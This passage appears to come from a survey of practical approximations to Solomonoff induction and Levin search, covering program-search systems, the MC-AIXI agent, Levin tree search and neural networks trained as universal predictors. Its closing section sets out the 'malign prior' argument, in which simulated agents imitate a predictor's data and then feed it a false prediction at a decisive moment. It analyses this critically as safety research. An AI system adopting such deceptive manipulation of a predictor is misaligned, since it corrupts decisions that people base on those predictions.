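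Infinitely many sets of 100 weights fit three examples. The usual training method, gradient descent, adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on the examples, but it never changes the weight of an input that is 0 in all of them. If half the inputs in each example are ones, about 12 of the 100 weights keep their initial values. Schmidhuber instead searched for a short program that prints all the weights, and a short program can't specify each of the 100 weights separately.

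Piepenbrock and Brugman (2020), in *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity*, repeated the experiment with the original 13 instructions, which include adding, copying, jumping and writing a weight. After 74 test runs and 17,384 steps, they had found two programs that fit the examples, and both count correctly on every input. One consists of the four numbers 1, 0, 2, 0. The pair "1, 0" writes the number stored at position 0 as the next weight, and "2, 0" jumps back to position 0. The number at position 0 is 1, the code for the write instruction, so the program keeps writing ones until it has set every weight. The other program, 1, 1, 2, 0, takes its 1 from position 1.

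In another of Schmidhuber's tasks, the correct output was the sum of the positions of the ones, so each weight had to equal its position. A reimplementation by cybertronai, which used a different instruction set, also learned from three examples and gave the correct output for all 200 new test inputs.

The searches learned a lot from very little data, but the answers were extremely short. Four numbers, each with 13 possible values, carry about 15 bits in total. Even so, Piepenbrock and Brugman had to limit the working memory to 10 cells, because the original limit of 1,000 allowed too many longer programs.

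Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber, in *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, later replaced the instruction set with frequency coefficients, which describe the weights as a sum of waves. They consider this more natural and often more practical. A few coefficients can describe a smooth pattern of weights, but they can't express arbitrary computations, which the 13 instructions could.

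*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) applies Levin search to mazes in which an agent sees only part of its surroundings. The paper reports that Levin search solved mazes with many more positions and obstacles than earlier researchers had solved, and that it easily outperformed Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action by trial and error. The version tested had a maximum program length, so it was not a universal searcher.

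They also let the search learn from one maze to the next. Whenever a program succeeded, they raised the probability p of each of its instructions to

p + γ × (1 − p)

where γ is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and lowered the probabilities of the alternatives. Suppose there are ten equally likely instructions and γ is 0.5. An instruction in the successful program then goes from 10% to 55%, and a program of ten such instructions becomes about 25 million times more probable. That helps if the next maze has a similar solution and hurts if it doesn't. Schmidhuber and colleagues had no proof that the changes would help, so they added a procedure that undoes any change that isn't followed by a higher average reward.

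### OOPS and the Towers of Hanoi

Schmidhuber's 2002 report *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* described a more principled way of reusing solutions. Its system, OOPS, solves a series of tasks in order and stores the programs that worked. On each new task, OOPS spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent solution, and it needs to test these only on the new task. It spends the other half on fresh programs, which have to solve all the tasks so far. Any program can copy and edit the stored ones, and can change the probabilities with which the search picks that program's remaining instructions.

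The main test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of n disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, or about a billion for 30 disks, but a short procedure generates it. The procedure moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it, using the same steps for each smaller stack.

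Without any training tasks, OOPS didn't get past the three-disk Tower of Hanoi in a week on a PC. Schmidhuber then started it on 30 easier tasks, writing n ones followed by n twos for each n from 1 to 30. OOPS solved the first five by repeatedly lengthening one clumsy program. At n = 6, after about 0.3 days, it found a general program that writes a 1, calls itself for n − 1, and then writes a 2. Within another three days it found a general Hanoi solver, which it used for every number of disks up to 30. The whole run took about four days and 679 billion steps, and 5% of them went to moving the 30 disks.

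The Hanoi solver has ten instructions. Three of them raise the probability of the instructions in the earlier program, and the other seven build the procedure. With the first three, the probability of picking the whole solver was 9.3 × 10^(−11). Without them, the probability of picking the seven essential instructions was 4.5 × 10^(−14). In terms of program length, training shortened the solver from about 44 bits to 33. Schmidhuber estimates that training made the search about 1,000 times faster, cutting it from several years to a few days.

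He also gave OOPS substantial prior knowledge. Its 73 starting instructions included one that moves a disk and two that swap the roles of the pegs, and he made the instructions that lead to these more probable. By his calculation, a search using only the seven instructions in the essential procedure would have solved the 10-disk problem in under an hour, with no training tasks. The procedure would then be about 20 bits long. Choosing the instructions with hindsight would therefore have saved more time than learning did, though the language would no longer have been universal.

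OOPS can't invent its own training tasks, and Schmidhuber warns that solving a badly chosen series of tasks can take longer than solving the final task alone. OOPS also has to undo the effects of every program it tests, which is possible in a simulation but may not be with a physical robot arm.

### Gigamachine

In *Gigamachine*, Özkural (2017) built a related system for desktop computers that searched for programs in Scheme, a general-purpose programming language. A grammar of Scheme guided the search, so the system never tried a program with a syntax error. After each solution, the system raised the probability of the grammar rules that had produced it and added the solution to the language as a new function.

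Özkural trained it on a series of small functions, with two to seven examples of each. The system tried 25,806 programs before it found one that squares a number. The fourth power took slightly fewer, 25,056, because the system could apply its squaring function twice. NAND, which is true unless both inputs are true, took 8.4 million. NOR, which is true only if both inputs are false, came next and took 428,000.

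The last function was the factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The system found a program that fit the first four examples but not the fifth, 4! = 24, and Özkural stopped the search after more than a day. He concluded that both the search and the learning needed major improvements if he was to keep using Scheme.

Scheme is a rich language, so even the one-line factorial is a long program for a search that tries alternatives blindly. When the system was searching for the squaring function, 97% of its candidates in one phase failed with errors. By the end of the series, 88% did. OOPS, by contrast, needed only five instructions for its first recursive program, because Schmidhuber had included instructions for defining and calling procedures.

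### MC-AIXI-CTW

AIXI averages over every computable environment and plans by considering every possible future. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng and colleagues built an agent, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, that replaces both parts with approximations a workstation can run.

The agent uses context tree weighting in place of the universal prior. A context tree predicts the next bit from the last few bits, for example "if the last two bits were 01, the next is a 1 with probability 80%". Some branches of the tree may use more of the preceding bits than others. The method averages over all trees up to a maximum depth, and a tree's weight halves with each extra bit needed to describe its shape. There are 458,330 trees of depth five or less, and Veness and colleagues used maximum depths of 32 to 96. Yet the method calculates the average exactly, and the work per bit grows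 only in proportion to the maximum depth.

The dominance argument also applies to this average. The agent's log loss exceeds that of the best tree by at most the number of bits needed to describe that tree's shape, plus the extra loss from learning the probability in each of the tree's contexts. The bound covers only comparisons with context trees, not all programs.

To plan, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates some possible futures and concentrates on the actions that have worked best so far. In one of the games, a mouse looks for cheese in a small maze, with four actions and 16 possible observations. Eight moves allow 64^8, or about 3 × 10^14, sequences of actions and observations, even ignoring the rewards. The agent played well with 500 simulations per move.

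The agent started without the rules and received only observations and rewards. The table shows how much experience it needed for near-optimal play.

| Game | Moves of experience | Search time per move |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| Corridor of four cells, all looking the same | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| 4 × 4 grid, with no information about position | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
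| Tiger: listen, then choose the door without the tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended Tiger: also stand up before opening a door | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Kuhn poker, with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

These are large amounts of experience for such small games. A context tree learns separate probabilities for each context, so experience with one tic-tac-toe position does little to improve the agent's predictions in a similar one. Exact Solomonoff induction would also include short programs for the rules of the game, which apply to every position. MC-AIXI-CTW therefore lacks much of the efficiency in learning from data that makes Solomonoff induction interesting, although it matched or beat the two other general learners that Veness and colleagues tested.

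They also replaced the planner with a simpler one that tries each action, continues with random moves, and averages the results. The agent did about as well in most of the games, so good predictions mattered more in those games than careful planning. The exception was Extended Tiger, where its average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

The hardest test was a version of Pacman with about 10^60 possible states. The agent saw only nearby walls and whatever was in its direct line of sight, and it could smell food at short range. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. One move of Pacman takes up 26 bits of history, so the agent's 96 bits of context covered fewer than four moves, which may explain the erratic behaviour.

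In theory, AIXI explores whenever the information is worth more than the reward it gives up. Calculating this required too much computation here, so the designers made the agent choose some moves at random. At first it did so between 90% and 99.99% of the time, depending on the game. The designers also set the depth of the trees and the planning distance for each game, and they considered it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) extends the agent to let its designers add background knowledge as logical statements, which makes it depend even more on what people already know about the task.

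### Levin tree search

Levin's way of dividing up time has been most useful in a method that doesn't search for programs at all. In Sokoban, for example, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and a solution is a sequence of moves. Laurent Orseau and colleagues introduced Levin tree search for such puzzles in 2018. A neural network, called the policy, gives a probability to each possible move, and the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its moves. The search explores sequences in order of their cost, which is

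(number of moves + 1) / probability of the sequence

This has the same form as the t × 2^l in Levin search's running time, with the policy's probability in place of 2^(−l).

The guarantee also has the same form. If a solution has cost C, the search explores at most C positions before finding it. The positions explored by then form a tree. Each branch ends in a sequence whose cost is at most C, so the number of positions along the branch is at most C times that sequence's probability. The probabilities of the branches add up to at most 1, so the tree has at most C positions.

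Suppose a solution takes 20 moves, with four choices at each move. The limit is about 2 × 10^13 positions if the policy gives every move equal probability, but only 173 if it gives each correct move a probability of 90%.

Most recent systems learn the policy by bootstrapping. They start with a random network, search within a fixed budget, train the network on the puzzles they solve, and raise the budget when they stop making progress. *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (2025) added a network that proposes intermediate goals. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applied Levin tree search to language models. Each move is a "thought", or step of reasoning, and the model's probabilities serve as the policy. The search's guarantee helps limit the number of queries to the model.

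The latest results, reported by Tuero, Buro and colleagues in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2026), come from a variant that in effect starts a new search from every position it reaches and divides its effort among these searches. Suppose a policy gives each half of a solution a probability of 1/1,000. The whole solution then has a probability of one in a million, so the limit for a single search is proportional to a million. If the searches from the start and from the halfway point each get a tenth of the effort, the limit is proportional to about 10,000.

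Tuero and colleagues tried three ways of deciding which positions deserve more effort: an estimate of the distance to the goal, a measure that favours newly reached regions of the puzzle, and a combination of both. The table gives the average number of positions each method explored on puzzles it hadn't trained on. Weighted A* is an older method that uses only an estimate of the distance.

| Puzzle | Plain Levin tree search | Combined version | Weighted A* |
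|---|---|---|---|
| BoulderDash (collect diamonds, then reach the exit) | 195,451 | 93 | 481 |
| CraftWorld (make objects from raw materials) | 306,224 | 1,348 | 1,888 |
| Sokoban | 1,914 | 1,736 | 1,201 |
| Travelling salesman on a grid | 217 | 56 | 180,381 |

The methods solved all the test puzzles, except for plain Levin tree search, which solved only 10 of 100 in BoulderDash. Tuero and colleagues note that methods did much worse if they hadn't finished training within the limit of about 11.5 days of processor time. The largest gaps therefore probably reflect poor policies as much as poor searching. In Sokoban, where every method learned well, the older Weighted A* explored the fewest positions.

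The combined version's advantage was clearer on harder BoulderDash maps, which had more irrelevant dirt. With dirt on 30% of the map, the 2025 method ran out of time after solving 11 of 10,000 training puzzles. The combined version solved almost all the puzzles even at 50%, in about 30 hours of processor time.

Levin tree search uses Levin's formula but, unlike his original search, is not universal. The designers provide the puzzle's rules and a test for the goal, and the search returns a list of moves for one puzzle, not a program that might solve others. If the policy gives the right moves tiny probabilities, the guarantee is as weak as that of unguided search.

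The program searches found only short programs, consistent with the running-time bound. The counting program was about 15 bits long and the Hanoi solver about 33 bits, even after training. The large speed gains came from instruction sets chosen for the task, well-ordered training tasks, and learned policies. Those gains depend on the new problem being similar to those the search was designed or trained for.

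### Reports of unsafe behaviour

The reports on OOPS, Gigamachine, MC-AIXI-CTW and the 2026 version of Levin tree search describe no unsafe behaviour. Tuero and colleagues foresee no immediate harm to society from their work, though they think its ideas could apply to planning outside games.

None of these experiments was designed to test for unsafe behaviour, and the systems had few ways to show any. The Pacman agent could only choose among four directions in a simulated maze. Özkural left Scheme's input, output and system functions out of Gigamachine's language, so its programs couldn't open a file. OOPS erased the changes made by each program it tested. The lack of unsafe behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a searcher would be safe if it could find much longer programs and act outside a simulation.

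## Experiments with neural networks trained to predict like Solomonoff induction

Plain Levin search starts from scratch on each new problem, whereas a neural network does most of its computation during training, which adjusts its weights using a large amount of data. Each prediction then takes a fixed and fairly small number of calculations. Researchers at Google DeepMind have used this approach to approximate Solomonoff induction. They trained networks on data from a very wide range of sources and tested how close the networks' predictions came to the ideal.

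### Why training on many sources gives a Bayesian predictor

Suppose we train a network on 800 sequences of coin tosses. Half come from a coin that always lands heads and half from a fair coin, and the network isn't told which. All 400 sequences from the first coin begin with two heads, as do about 100 from the fair coin. The third toss is heads in about 450 of those 500 sequences. Training minimises log loss, which is lowest when the predicted probability matches the actual frequency, so a well-trained network gives heads a probability of 90% after two heads.

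Bayes' rule gives the same number. Seeing two heads multiplies the fair coin's weight by 1/4, so the coin that always lands heads now has 80% of the total weight, and the probability of heads is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%. The network's predictions are Bayesian, even though nobody programmed it to use Bayes' rule, because the proportions of the sources in the training data act as a prior.

This holds for any collection of sources, since no predictor has a lower expected log loss on data from a mixture than the mixture itself. In their review of this line of work, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) call such a network an amortised Bayesian predictor, because the work of inference is done once, during training. The weights don't change afterwards, so the network adapts to a new sequence only through its memory of the sequence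 so far.

The argument assumes that the network can represent the mixture and that training finds it. For simple sources, we can test these assumptions by comparing the network with the exact Bayesian predictor. Genewein and colleagues describe experiments with LSTMs, networks that read one symbol at a time and keep a memory between symbols. On coin flips, the LSTMs matched the exact predictor, and their internal states corresponded to its running counts of heads and tails. On coins whose bias changed without warning, their total log loss over 256 tosses was within roughly 0.01 bits of the exact predictor's.

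### Networks trained on the output of random programs

When a network is trained on the outputs of random programs run on a universal machine, the mixture it learns to imitate is the universal prior. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues were the first to train networks this way, in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They limited each program to 1,000 steps, 256 output symbols and 200 memory cells, so the networks' actual target was a time-bounded form of Solomonoff induction.

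The programs were in BrainPhoque, a tiny language whose seven instructions move along a tape, raise or lower the number in the current cell, jump, and print. For example, a program can raise a cell to 1 and then repeatedly print and raise it, which gives 1, 2, 3 and so on. Most random programs print nothing interesting. Choosing the instructions with unequal probabilities produced 137 times as many interesting programs. As with Sterkenburg's biased coins, the resulting prior is still universal under mild conditions, chiefly that every program keeps some chance of being generated.

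The researchers compared five kinds of network, each in three sizes: simple recurrent networks, LSTMs, two recurrent designs with a stack or tape added as memory, and Transformers, which can look back at all the earlier symbols and are the design behind current language models. Each network trained for 500,000 steps on 128 sequences at a time, so it saw at most 64 million different sequences. Any particular program longer than about 26 bits has less than a one in 64 million chance of being drawn, so it probably generated none of these sequences.

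The larger networks predicted better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. Grau-Moya and colleagues took the programs that generated the test sequences, removed instructions that did nothing, and calculated a baseline from the probability of drawing each shortened program. This baseline is an upper limit on the ideal predictor's log loss. All the networks beat it, which is an achievement because they never saw the programs. But the limit is loose, because the ideal predictor also adds up the weights of all the other programs that print the same sequence, so nobody knows how far the networks were from the ideal.

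Grau-Moya and colleagues then tested the networks on tasks they hadn't trained on. Transformers transferred best to a set of 15 small problems, such as arithmetic and reversing a string, though the gain in accuracy was small. LSTMs transferred best to sequences from context trees, the kind of hypothesis that MC-AIXI-CTW used. The baseline was a predictor that gives every symbol the same probability. That is easy to beat, so the result shows that some patterns carry over but doesn't show much about how many.

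When Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the context-tree sequences themselves, the large Transformers and LSTMs matched the exact Bayesian predictor on sequences of 256 symbols, the training length. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the LSTMs did fairly well but the Transformers failed, whereas the exact predictor works at any length. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) suggests that the cause was how these Transformers numbered positions in a sequence, because they had not been trained on positions above 256. A network can therefore match the ideal almost perfectly at the lengths it was trained on and stop matching it at longer ones for reasons unrelated to Bayes' rule.

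### A small average error can hide a very large one

A trained network never matches the mixture exactly. Li and Teng asked how much of Solomonoff induction's guarantee still holds when a predictor only approximates the mixture. They counted a predictor as close if, on sequences drawn from the mixture, its expected total log loss exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits.

Averaged over sources according to the prior, the damage is small. The expected total of squared errors rises by at most η × ln 2, or 0.007 if η is 0.01. On a single source with prior weight w, however, the total can be as large as

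1.1 × (log(1/w) + η/w)

A source of complexity K has a weight of roughly 2^(−K), so the second term is of order η × 2^K. If K is 30 and η is 0.01, the term is about 10^7. The total for exact Solomonoff induction on the same source is at most about 21, ignoring the machine-dependent constant.

The theorem would be less worrying if no predictor came near that limit, but Li and Teng construct one that does:

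1. Take a source that always prints the same sequence, and an opening of that sequence to which the mixture gives a very small probability q. The sequence might be 30 patternless bits followed by zeros forever, with q about 2^(−30).
2. Copy the mixture's predictions everywhere except after this opening. There, replace the next N predictions along the sequence with 1/2.
3. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, and only if the opening occurs, so all of them together add at most q × N bits on average. Choosing N = η/q keeps the total within η.

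With these numbers, N is about 10.7 million. On this source the opening always occurs, so the predictor treats ten million zeros in a row as coin flips. Each zero adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of about 5.4 million. In the average over all sources, this failure adds only 5.4 million × 2^(−30), or 0.005, so it hardly shows.

Li and Teng prove that errors of order η × 2^K are possible on infinitely many sources. They used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, then checked and revised them. The construction above is short enough to check by hand.

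An error of 10^7 requires a sequence more than ten million symbols long, but errors can be proportionally as large in a short sequence. In a 256-bit sequence that begins with the same 30 bits, replacing all 226 remaining predictions with coin flips adds only about 0.0000002 bits to the average loss, too little to notice in training. A 30-bit source also had only about a 6% chance of appearing at all among 64 million random programs.

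The theorem shows that a low average loss doesn't imply good performance on every source, but it doesn't show that trained networks fail in this way. The constructed predictor is built to be bad on one source, while a network that has learned to continue runs of zeros elsewhere will probably continue this one.

Genewein and colleagues split a network's expected loss on a given source into the source's own randomness, the ideal mixture's regret, and the gap between the mixture and the network. But they measure this gap on data from the mixture, as Li and Teng measure η. The three parts therefore add up to the network's loss on average over sources, but not necessarily on any one source. On a source with weight w in the mixture, the gap may be up to about 1/w times as large as the measured one.

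Li and Teng's theorem implies that any predictor that stays within a finite η of the universal mixture, over sequences of unlimited length, has finite total error on every computable sequence. Putnam's construction shows that no computable predictor has this property. A real network can therefore stay within η of the universal mixture only up to some fixed length, or approximate a mixture over a narrower set of sources.

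#### Protecting rare sources

If we only care about average performance across a family of sources, the family's total prior weight matters more than the weight of each member. Suppose a family has a total weight of 1/1,000 in the training data and η is 0.01. Li and Teng prove that the average error on the family exceeds that of an ideal predictor designed for it by at most 28. If the designers raise the family's share of the data to 10% and train to the same accuracy, the limit falls to about 3. This supports the common practice of adding examples of important but rare tasks, including artificial examples, though the designers have to know in advance which tasks those are.

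Another remedy is to train the network to minimise the average square of each sequence's total log loss, so that sequences it predicts very badly count for more. This replaces the term η/w with its square root, apart from some smaller terms. In the example, it falls from 10^7 to about 3,300 if the network comes equally close to the best possible score on the new measure.

The choice of universal machine also matters more for an approximation than for the exact predictor. If two machines' program lengths differ by up to c bits, a network trained with one machine and tested with the other may have an average excess error of order c + η × 4^c. For c = 10 and η = 0.01, the second term is about 10,000. For the exact predictor, switching machines adds only about ten bits of log loss.

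Finally, networks learn from finite samples, and Li and Teng prove that the extra average error this causes shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences. But the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If that probability is 2^(−30), the guarantee becomes useful only at around 10^18 training sequences.

### Language models as compressors

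Nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for ordinary text, so tests of large language models measure prediction indirectly, through compression. Any predictor can be turned into a compressor whose files are about as long as its total log loss, so better prediction means smaller files. Delétang and colleagues used models trained only on text to compress images and audio. The table gives some of their results as Genewein and colleagues report them, with the compressed size as a percentage of the original. Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.

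| Compressor | Text | Images | Audio | Images, counting the model's own size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNG (made for images) | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 | 61.7 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 60.9 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 216.5 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,048.0 |

The small Transformer more than doubled the size of the images, while Chinchilla compressed them better than a format designed for images. Genewein and colleagues take this as evidence that large models learn general patterns from text and can apply them to unfamiliar data.

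The last column adds the size of the model, which the recipient of a compressed file would need to unpack it. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while the images take up only one. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, also find that large pretrained models compress worse than standard methods on this measure. They trained much smaller Transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images or audio. Models with up to 20 million parameters could beat the standard methods with their size included, but only on the kinds of data they had been trained on. The ability to compress unfamiliar kinds of data must therefore appear between 20 million and a few billion parameters, or depend on the models' training data.

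The third column shows that a trained model can adapt to a new kind of data without any change to its weights. The last column is closer to the regret bound, which also counts the length of the rival predictor's program. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, or about 1.1 trillion bits, so the bound guarantees nothing on a one-gigabyte file.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good compression doesn't show that a model weighs explanations by program length. A compressor can do well using only statistical regularities, such as the tendency of neighbouring pixels to be similar. Predicting the binary digits of π would distinguish weighing programs from exploiting statistical regularities. A short program prints the digits, so Solomonoff induction soon predicts them almost perfectly, but they appear random to a method that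 only counts recurring patterns.

But networks can learn more than simple statistics. Ruoss and colleagues trained one with 270 million parameters on 530 million chess positions that a strong chess program, Stockfish, had evaluated. The network solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles and reached a tournament rating of 2,299 without searching through possible moves, according to Genewein and colleagues. All the puzzles were new to it, so memory can't explain the result. Stockfish had a rating of 2,711 with a twentieth of a second per move. A single pass through a network can therefore replace much of a long calculation, though this network had half a billion worked answers to learn from.

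### Learning a rule from little data

These experiments don't measure information efficiency directly, because the networks had seen enormous amounts of data before the test. The chess network and the text models show what networks can store through training, but not how little training would have been enough.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits well has learned the law that governs them. They trained a Transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. This should have been easy for a network that already used Newton's law of gravitation, but the formulas that best described its outputs were not Newton's law, and they changed with the sample of data. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the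 network had learned rules of thumb specific to predicting positions.

This result doesn't conflict with the theorem about mixtures. Training on positions rewards accurate positions, whatever calculation produces them, and doesn't test whether the network has the forces right. But the result does weaken the case for inferring from good predictions that a network has learned physics. The programs with the most weight in the universal prior are short, and a short program for many different orbits would probably contain the law of gravity once and reuse it. The network's training didn't require it to reuse a single law in this way.

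*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes another experiment that tried to enforce this economy. It presents CompressARC, a system for solving ARC-AGI puzzles. In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. CompressARC trains a small network on a single puzzle, with no earlier training on anything else. It minimises description length, the number of bits needed to specify both the network's solution and its errors. A network that memorised the examples would need many bits, so minimising description length favours a rule that covers all of them. A prize that Hutter set up for compressing Wikipedia inspired the method, which the paper describes as an attempt to approximate the best possible compressor with a neural network.

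CompressARC solved about a fifth of the benchmark's evaluation puzzles. The score is modest, but the system had only a few examples per puzzle, so its result is better evidence of learning from little data than any pretrained model's. It is weaker evidence for a universal method, because the network's architecture determines which rules count as short, as the choice of machine does in Solomonoff induction, and people designed that architecture knowing what the puzzles look like.

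### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt could be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Genewein and colleagues consider such models among the most practical approximations so far, although they add that the gap to the ideal is still large and will never close. They argue that books, code and mathematics come from many different processes, so a model that minimises log loss on them approaches a Bayesian mixture over many different hypotheses. Human text also has an advantage over random programs, because it resembles the tasks people care about.

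The claim that these models behave like Bayesians is testable, and the results are mixed. If the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after the next observation. Someone who gives heads 60% now can't expect to give it 70% on average after one more toss. Genewein and colleagues report that Falck and colleagues found systematic violations of this rule in leading language models, but reply that the theory describes only a perfectly trained network. That is correct, so we can't tell from the theory alone how Bayesian any actual model is.

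The further claim that the mixture resembles Solomonoff's is harder to test. Grau-Moya and colleagues welcome the theorem that one can change the probabilities of programs and still have a universal prior, because it lets them favour useful programs. But Sterkenburg, who had published a similar result in 2017, concludes that because so many different priors are universal, we can infer very little from a prior's universality about which predictions a method will make after a realistic amount of data. He thinks the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

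Sterkenburg discusses a study by Mingard and colleagues (2025), who set a network's weights at random and looked at which functions it computed. Functions that a standard compression method could describe briefly came up far more often than others, which may help explain why such networks generalise well. Sterkenburg finds this interesting, but doubts that it helps to call the compression method a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. In his view, the network is biased towards particular kinds of pattern, and the useful question is which data suit that bias.

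One could also try to learn the right machine from data. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an ideal learner that holds a prior over many possible universal priors and updates it with experience. The paper concedes that this learner is as incomputable as Solomonoff induction and that its suggestions for practice may be just as impractical.

Sterkenburg's criticism applies less to the small experiments than to the claims about language models. For coin flips and context trees, researchers fixed the set of hypotheses and their weights in advance, calculated the exact answer, and found that the networks matched it. Nobody has chosen a universal machine in advance and measured how far a language model's predictions are from those of Solomonoff induction on that machine.

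## The argument that some hypotheses would manipulate the predictor

The random programs that DeepMind's networks learned from could run for only 1,000 steps. Solomonoff induction has no such limit, so its hypotheses include programs that simulate whole universes for billions of years. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that some of these universes would contain intelligent beings who try to influence the predictions. They would arrange for their program to print the data we observe. Then, when an important decision depended on the next prediction, they would make the program print something false that served their own goals. If hypotheses of this kind hold much of the weight, the universal prior is malign.

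Christiano later called his original post unclear. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives a fuller version of the argument, with examples and rough numbers. Most of the debate since then has been in forum posts and their comments.

### The premises

The argument needs six premises:

1. A short program can simulate a whole universe. The universal prior ignores running time, so a simulation loses no weight by running for billions of years.
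2. Some of these universes develop agents, meaning beings that have goals and plan how to reach them. Over time the agents spread and gain control of much of their surroundings.
3. The agents discover that their universe has simple laws. They conclude that programs simulating it have substantial weight in the universal prior.
4. They work out who in other universes relies on the universal prior for important decisions, and what data those predictors have seen.
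5. Some of them care enough about other universes to spend resources on influencing them.
6. They control some part of their universe that a short program might read out. There they write the data that a predictor has seen, and at the decisive moment they write a false continuation.

No signal passes between the universes, so the agents' actions matter only because the predictor's probabilities depend on what every program prints, including the programs that simulate the agents.

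Xu illustrates the sixth premise with a program that simulates our universe. Every hour from the year 2100, it prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. People could control the program's output by moving iron, but the program is too long to have much weight, so they would do better to look for places that are easier to describe. Xu's example of a simpler universe is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Agents living there might try to control the cells near the starting pattern, because a program can specify those cells in few bits.

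The manipulators' program contains no instruction to switch from correct predictions to false ones. It contains the laws of a universe, a starting state and a place to read from, and the switch follows from what the inhabitants decide to do. This answers the objection that lying takes extra code. In the hand-worked example, "0101, then ones" was three bits longer than "Alternate", so one might expect a program that predicts correctly for a million bits and then switches to be longer than one that continues predicting correctly.

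An indirect method also doesn't always make a program longer. Xu invents a programming language in which the writer has to type every letter of a command ten times. The shortest way to write most programs in it is to type one command, `exec`, with each letter repeated, and then give it an ordinary Python program as text. Similarly, the shortest program that prints our data might simulate a different universe whose inhabitants calculate the data.

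### Counting the bits

An honest program simulates our universe and outputs what our camera records. The manipulators' program prints the same bits until the decisive moment, so until then Bayes' rule leaves the ratio between the two programs' weights unchanged. That ratio depends only on the programs' lengths and the chance that the agents do what the argument requires. If one civilisation in 1,000 tries to manipulate the predictor, this reduces the weight of the manipulators' program about as much as making it 10 bits longer would.

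All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Honest program | Manipulators' program |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Where to read the output | 300 bits (our camera) | 60 bits (a place the agents control) |
| The agents make the attempt | – | 10 bits (1 in 1,000) |
| The agents choose to imitate our data | – | 30 bits (1 in a billion) |
| Total | 700 bits | 500 bits |

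With these numbers, the manipulators' program has 2^200 times the weight of the honest one. If the honest program could specify our camera in 80 bits instead of 300, it would have about a million times the weight of the manipulators' program.

The 30 bits cover the choice of which data to imitate. If the manipulators pick at random from a billion data streams worth influencing, one attempt in a billion imitates ours. Their program also has to print exactly what our camera records, but they can get that data by simulating our universe and looking at the camera. The simulation takes a great deal of computation but adds nothing to the length of the program.

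The honest program has to single out our camera from every place in the universe. Christiano points out that a camera someone uses to make decisions is more important than other spots on Earth but no easier to describe. If one data stream in a quadrillion matters, agents who consider only the streams that matter need about 50 fewer bits to specify one.

The agents can also restrict themselves to predictors that use a universal machine on which the agents' own universe has a short description. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a machine, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Ignoring the other universes and decisions saves 30 to 40 bits in total.

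Xu also estimates the length of the manipulators' program. People who compete to write the shortest programs have fitted the Game of Life into as few as 6 bytes, though other versions take up to 96. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that gives rise to intelligent life and 2 bytes for the place to read from. The total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. Xu thinks the observations that identify an important decision would take up at least a megabyte, which seems to leave plenty of room to describe a universe whose inhabitants care about that decision.

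These figures support the argument less than they appear to. The 8 bytes describe a square of 64 cells, and Xu supports the guess with a 10-cell pattern that grows forever and a 12-cell pattern that copies itself in a variant of the game. Neither pattern is close to intelligent life. The 6-byte version of the Game of Life also depends on a convenient language, and the hypothesis is 720 bits longer for a predictor whose machine needs the 96-byte version. Finally, the megabyte is the size of the data, which doesn't show that the shortest honest program is long, since "Alternate" is only five bits and prints endless data.

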